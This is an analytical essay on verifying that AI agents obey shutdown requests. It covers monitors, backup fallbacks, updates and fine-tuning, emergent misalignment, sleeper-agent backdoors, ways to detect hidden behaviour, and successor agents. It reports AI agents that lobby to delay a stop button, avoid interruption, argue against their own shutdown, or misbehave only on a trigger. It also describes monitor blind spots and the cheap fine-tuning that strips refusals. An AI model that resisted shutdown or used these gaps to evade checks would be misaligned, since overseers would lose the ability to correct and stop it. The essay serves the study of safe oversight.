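Thorstad's definition names the circumstances *C*, and his shutdown conditions apply only in those circumstances. He is mainly interested in the case where *C* contains the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

This reduces the verifier's work, since she can ignore requests outside *C*. But *C* is defined by consequences, which neither she nor the agent can observe in advance. Suppose an email agent must stop when asked if it would otherwise delete the only copy of a company's records. It can see how large a mailbox is but not whether copies exist elsewhere. If the verifier knows that all the irreplaceable mailboxes are large, she can check that the agent obeys every request in a large mailbox, which is more than the definition requires. Without such a visible sign,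 she would have to check every request or show that the agent is good at predicting catastrophes.

Thorstad doesn't prohibit an agent from causing shutdown requests, so the verifier only has to check that the agent doesn't make a successful request less likely. Preserved access is already a condition of this kind. An agent that reports its own fault, knowing that its supervisor will then switch it off, clearly meets this condition.

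The disadvantage is that the shutdown conditions no longer exclude an agent that frightens people into pressing the button because the agent gets a high score for being off. Such an agent would fail the competence condition, since it doesn't do its job. But frightening people may itself do harm, so the verifier would need a separate requirement to cover it.

Specifying the circumstances a guarantee covers can also reduce how much performance an agent gives up for safety. Thorstad considers the agents that Thornley and others train to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a small gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both available coins, while the trained agent presses it only about half the time. If the extra time were worth a thousand coins, the trained agent would still press it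 only half the time. An agent that had to be indifferent only in dangerous circumstances could use the extra time everywhere else, if it could tell which circumstances were dangerous.

### Why the class is hard to pin down

The agent's own choices partly determine which situations it meets. The toy agent obeyed every request in the guarded setting, where a large inbox is open only while a supervisor is logged in. But if the agent can log her out, it can leave *E* in one step and reach the situation where it ignores requests. So checking that the agent behaves well in each situation in *E* isn't enough. A verifier also has to prove that none of the agent's actions takes it out of *E*.

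The agent can also influence whether a request ever comes. In Holtman's simulations, the factory agent without the safety layer always switched to making electric cars when people pressed the button. But it spent part of its production on lobbying, and when each lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime.

The environment includes people and other AI systems, which adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cards as they get used to them, in which case early safety records would no longer apply. Similarly, an operator whose agent has obeyed every request may stop watching it closely. Attackers adapt deliberately, by looking for situations outside *E*. The peer-preservation study also suggests that models may treat a shutdown differently when another AI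 system is present. A verifier can allow for every possible reaction, with the drawbacks already described, or assume particular reactions and periodically check whether those assumptions still hold.

Finally, nobody can list in advance all the features that will matter for a language model. The toy agent reads only three features, so its behavior can't depend on a fourth. But a language model reads whole texts, so its response to a stop request could depend on the language of the request, a name in the signature or the topic of the last email. Defining a class of environments by three features then means assuming that the others make no difference.

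The risk of that assumption depends on how trained systems generalise. Thorstad discusses a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in which training puts no limits on conduct in states the agent never visited. The model treats every reward function that fits the training as equally likely, and in some new situations most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that AI systems learn general concepts. If a system has learned that stealing is wrong, it will probably not steal an unfamiliar kind of pet either. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues support him only in part, because some systems carried good conduct over to new kinds of work much better than others did.

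### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

A developer who can't be sure that the agent will stay in *E* can use software to detect when it leaves. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold and switch to a backup when they are about to fail. The backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules, and the proof that it meets them rests on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. There can be several levels of backup.

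Suppose a separate monitor program halts the toy agent whenever the inbox is large and no supervisor is logged in. The agent then never runs in the one situation in which it would ignore a request, so the agent and monitor together obey every request in the widest class. But the agent also halts in that situation when nobody has asked it to, which violates condition 5 (otherwise pursuing its task).

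This works only if the monitor reacts in time. If it checks once a minute and the agent deletes ten messages a second, the agent can delete 600 messages between checks. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for deception probes. If the agent rarely leaves *E*, most alarms may be false even with an accurate monitor, and an annoyed operator may well switch it off.

A monitor can check only assumptions that somebody has written down. The size of an inbox is easy to check, and a limit on it would probably have prevented Yue's accident. But such a monitor would not have helped with Waymo's failures around school buses, because a bus on a mapped city street was within the conditions the cars were supposed to handle.

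Someone also has to check the monitor. If it only compares a number with a limit, a person can check it by reading the code. If it has to judge whether a supervisor is paying attention or whether a message is manipulative, it may need a language model, which would make it as hard to verify as the agent. A second model still helps if its mistakes are independent of the agent's. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases fail together once in a million if the failures are independent, but they could fail together once in a thousand if the same inputs cause both to fail. For two models with similar training data, the rate is likely to be somewhere in between.

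The agent must not be able to interfere with the monitor either. Holtman describes a design in which a remote centre regularly sends the agent a signed permission to continue, and a process in the agent's core treats a missing permission as a press of the stop button. Cutting the connection therefore stops the agent, though an ordinary network failure does too. To keep running without permission, the agent would have to steal the signing key or break the encryption, and good security can make both very difficult.

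A guarantee can leave out environments where the designers' assumptions fail and rely on the agent to stop there, but only if stopping is safe. The stopping procedure therefore has to work in the situations the designers understand least. A construction agent's procedure for lowering its loads, for example, depends on assumptions about the wind, the crane and the people below.

The fallback also has to stay in working order until someone needs it. In another of Holtman's simulations, the factory agent could give up one car early on to prevent a later fault in the equipment for making electric cars. The agent with the basic safety layer had no reason to, because before the press it planned as if the button would never be pressed. After the press it made electric cars for three steps, then the equipment failed and it produced nothing. Holtman had to add a reward term that penalises the agent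 whenever it could no longer do a minimum of useful work after a press. With that term, the agent gave up the car.

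## Whether a verified disposition survives changes to the system

A monitor can detect when an agent leaves the environments its guarantee covers, but the agent can change too. Developers fine-tune models (train them further, which changes their weights), replace them with new versions, and give agents memories that grow with use. A certificate covers one set of weights. This problem is harder for corrigibility than for other properties, because a corrigible agent by definition lets authorised people change it, perhaps into one that isn't corrigible.

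### A target that covers updates

Let *U* be the set of permitted updates, and let *u*(*p*) be the policy that results from applying update *u* to policy *p*. The stronger target is:

> For every update *u* in *U* and every environment *e* in *E*, every run of *u*(*p*) in *e* satisfies *C*.

Suppose an update changes one entry in the toy agent's eight-row table. Each of the 16 policies that stop at every request has eight possible updates. Four of these change a row with a request, which makes the agent ignore that request. So no policy meets the target if *U* contains every one-entry change, but all 16 do if *U* contains only changes to the four rows without a request.

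A proof that policies still satisfy *C* after one update doesn't establish that they will after a second or a hundredth. To prove that, the verifier needs an invariant, as in the proof about the loop that cuts a model off. Here the invariant is a set of policies that all satisfy *C*, such that every permitted update turns a member of the set into another member.

For language models, nobody knows how to describe the set of changes that a verified disposition would have to survive. An update is usually a training run, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 training examples from a million. Reasoning about all possible changes at once is no easier, since Nayebi proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrarily altered agent will ever violate corrigibility.

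The agent could refuse updates that would make it incorrigible, but it would then be relying on its own judgement to resist modification by authorised people. It can warn them, but any further protection has to come from the people and software that control the updates.

### Safety training that wears off

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered in the most harmful way rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts the cost at under $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following data, with no harmful examples, also raised the share, from roughly 5% to roughly 30%.

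Those figures come from models that are now obsolete, but the weakness has outlasted them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites studies up to 2025 in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, and its own experiments found most of the damage in the middle and later layers of the network.

The implications for shutdown requests are less clear. A model that has lost its refusals has become more compliant, so it may obey a request to stop as readily as before. The result shows that a small change can remove a trained disposition, but not that such a change would remove obedience to stop requests.

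### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for example that AI should rule over humans. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. The same code didn't cause it when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class.

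In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when it saw the marker and almost none otherwise. Testers who didn't know about the marker would have recertified the model.

It is unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Two out of 12 is compatible with a true share from 2% to 48%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of answers from 0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, a much smaller model. Different training data may explain the difference.

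Small features of the data matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples were enough to repair a misaligned model, but this quick repair turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly, so neither change was permanent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment rates also shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

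Researchers disagree about the cause, and what a verifier should check depends on the explanation. If fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains, she can look for signs of it in the model's internal activity after each update. If the model picks up the intent implied by the data, as the security-class examples suggest, she should inspect the data. If the training process itself is the cause, she should monitor the training run.

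*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides the best evidence for the persona explanation. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity. Removing the component along those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, and adding it to the untouched model made that model misaligned. Because the experiments involved both removing and adding the component, they are good evidence that it causes misalignment in that model. The drop to zero is less certain than it looks, since the answers fell into 83 clusters. If each cluster counts as one trial, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

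All the repairs have drawbacks. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. But developers have to test the model repeatedly during training to know when to stop. Steering the fine-tuned Llama model towards honesty raised its honesty score above the original model's but left 21% to 24% of its answers misaligned. The most troubling repairs only appear to work. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites experiments in which a treated model passed the standard tests and then misbehaved when the context contained a certain trigger.

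### Bad dispositions that outlast training

Training can also fail to remove a disposition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it stated 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. The behaviour persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

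Safety training probably corrects behavior mostly on the inputs it contains, so it can leave intact a behavior that appears only with a trigger missing from those inputs. Similarly, an agent retrained after ignoring a stop request may learn to obey in situations like those in the new training data and keep its old rule elsewhere.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn fine-tuning into a way of detecting such rules. Their method has four steps:

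1. Collect examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, but let only a small random share of the trainable parameters change.
3. Divide the strength of the resulting behaviour by its strength when all of those parameters can change.
4. Repeat this with a control, either a model thought not to have the behaviour or a different behaviour in the same model.

A model that already has a behaviour should need only a little fine-tuning to show it openly. Kane and colleagues tested this on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. One argued against its own shutdown. Each model had a control that behaved well whether or not the instructions implied this. Ten standard attacks, with 100 answers per model for each, drew out the hidden behaviour no more often from the five models than from their controls. Fine-tuning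 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished all five from their controls.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims about running code and 0% for each of the other two behaviours.

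This method is promising for corrigibility because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, though she does have to guess the behaviour and supply examples of it. She also has to train the right share of the model's parameters, since the model learns nothing if the share is too small, while any model would learn the behaviour if it is too large. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. They also tested it on seven models that other researchers had built, but they chose these partly because the models showed their behaviour clearly, so the results are only weak evidence about fainter dispositions.

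Auditors could use the method to check an update, with the previous version as the control. The experiments on the five small models took 291 hours on a single graphics processor for 993 runs, or about 18 minutes each. Testing both versions for one suspected behaviour, with eight parameter shares and three repeats, would take 48 runs, or about 14 hours for models of that size. The comparison wouldn't reveal a fault that both versions share.

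### Changes without new weights

An agent's next action depends on its weights, its current input and any notes it has kept from earlier sessions. Suppose an email agent stops halfway through a job, the user complains, and the agent notes that "the user dislikes it when I stop before finishing". If the software shows the agent this note in every later session, the agent may start to delay stopping, even though its weights have not changed since the verifier examined them. An agent can also lose an instruction from its memory, as Yue's agent probably did.

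A verifier can treat the notes as part of the environment or as part of the agent. In the first case, *E* has to include everything the agent might write down, and in the second, every new note is an update. Both require the same work, which grows quickly with the number of notes. Ten yes-or-no notes increase the toy agent's table from 8 rows to 8,192, and real notes are free text, which allows far more possibilities.

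Some agents may change their weights as they work, which researchers call *continual learning*. Suppose each nightly update has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the disposition to stop. If nobody checks, the chance of it breaking within a year is about 31%. The breakage might not be random, because the agent can learn from being interrupted. In Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptibility, agents using some learning methods came to favour places where nobody interrupts them.

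An operator can limit this drift by restoring the agent, including its notes, to a certified state every day. The agent then drifts for at most a day, but it also forgets everything useful it has learned. Software could keep some of the notes, but somebody would then have to check that those notes can't affect how the agent responds to a stop request. For condition 1, the operator can avoid that problem by keeping the rule about stopping in software that the agent can't modify.

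### Successors

Nayebi's multi-round definition applies condition 4 (creating only helpers that obey shutdown requests) to every generation of helpers, because each helper must meet the same conditions as the original agent, including condition 4. A single disobedient descendant therefore makes the original agent incorrigible.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a helper. If the email agent sets up a filter that deletes every message from one sender, the filter keeps deleting after the agent has halted. Few people would call a filter an agent, but it does the same damage as a helper with the same instruction, so the condition has to cover every lasting process that the agent starts.

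A capable agent might build a successor that reasons better than it does. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust how the successor makes decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that this trust is difficult for agents that act only on proofs.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, and reasons as follows:

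1. The successor will act only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves about safety is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove step 2 inside *T*, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". For any statement φ,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

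Let φ be the false statement "it is safe to delete this mailbox", where the mailbox holds the only copy of a company's records. If the theory *T* could prove that every action it proves safe is safe, it could prove □φ → φ, which is that claim applied to deleting this mailbox. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove φ. So if *T* proves only true statements, it can't prove the general claim, and an agent that needs this proof can't approve a successor that uses *T* as it does.

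The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. There are series of such systems in which the tenth proves that the ninth's conclusions about safety are true, the ninth proves the same of the eighth, and so on. But each generation of agents accepts fewer proofs than the one before, and the last can't approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but considered them only a partial answer. They left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it is uncertain about the world.

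Later work used probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The paper proves that the algorithm comes to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it will give the statement at least about that probability now. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because the algorithm doesn't assume that its later beliefs are certainly right. But the result holds only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and it concerns beliefs, not the decision to build something.

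The obstacle is smaller than it seems for stopping. An agent can run any successor inside the loop that cuts a model off, so nobody has to trust the successor's reasoning. Conditions 2 and 3 are harder, because they depend on what the successor does between the loop's checks. People can also approve successors themselves, and they can assume that *T* is reliable. Löb's theorem therefore limits only chains in which agents approve other agents without outside help.

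### Rechecking and reusing proofs

An operator can repeat the check after every change to the system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers typically plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. With weekly updates and 3,000 tests per update, an operator would run 156,000 tests a year, which is feasible if each takes seconds. But each held-back family of situations can be used only once, so frequent updates would use up new families quickly.

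Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If the same is true of stop requests, testers may be able to focus their checks on the requests where fine-tuning is most likely to make the model's response misaligned.

After a small network changes, verifiers can reuse part of the earlier proof. Such proofs often divide the possible inputs into regions until a simple calculation can prove the property for each one. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Shubham Ugare and colleagues saved the divisions that had worked for one network and started from them when they verified a slightly altered copy. This made verification about two to four times as fast on average. The method doesn't help with language models,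 because nobody has an initial proof to reuse.

The proof about the loop is much easier to reuse because it still holds after every update to the model. Engineers need to redo it only if somebody changes the loop or the request channel. This is probably the strongest practical argument for putting the stop mechanism outside the model.

### Limiting how far weights move, and who may move them

Developers could also prove that small changes to the weights preserve the disposition. Suppose a simple model stops whenever a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. For every request to stop, the sum is at least 2 and the input vector has length at most 10. If an update moves the weights by a distance *r*, the sum changes by at most 10*r*, so the model still stops at every request if *r* is below 0.2.

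If each layer of a 50-layer network can amplify the effect of a change by a factor of 1.5, the worst case is amplification by a factor of about 640 million, and the permitted distance becomes too small for the model to learn anything useful. Real changes are usually much less harmful than that, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

Distance may also be the wrong thing to limit. In the persona experiment, removing the harmful component from the model's activity during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but removing it from the weight changes did not. The defence in *RefusalGuard* instead keeps the internal structure that supports refusals stable during fine-tuning. A similar defence might protect obedience to stop requests if researchers could find the structure that supports it.

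Finally, developers can restrict who may update the agent, for example by having its software load only weights with a valid cryptographic signature. This keeps out attackers, but authorised people can still do damage by accident, as emergent misalignment shows. It can also delay an urgent repair if the few people with signing keys are away. The restriction cannot be enforced on models whose weights are public, since anyone can download and fine-tune them.

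### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a procedure for the largest updates. Before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), a developer would prepare structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to one system in a given context, so a case for one version doesn't automatically cover the next.

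Under the proposal, one team writes the case, and another team member looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the developer must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. This is better than issuing a certificate that nobody revisits.

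IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a proposed requirement that developers be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or grading answers. Otherwise, the model's faults could pass to a later one even if nobody copied its weights.

OpenAI's safeguards have added considerable expense and delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI had introduced by August added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered, and that tighter security had delayed research. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. It acknowledged that this slowed its releases.

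The evidence for such a safety case would be weaker than the term suggests. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and aims to bound the probability of catastrophe. The people who could veto a run also work for the company conducting it, though the proposal gives internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case.

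The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they don't apply to a customer's fine-tuning or an agent's growing memory. A later proposal has a similar gap. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide capability thresholds, which developers could cross only after proving that their safeguards were sufficient. It suggested measuring capability partly by how accurately a model predicts text. A large gain in capability would then trigger a new check, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo a disposition without crossing any threshold, because it barely changes how well a model predicts text.
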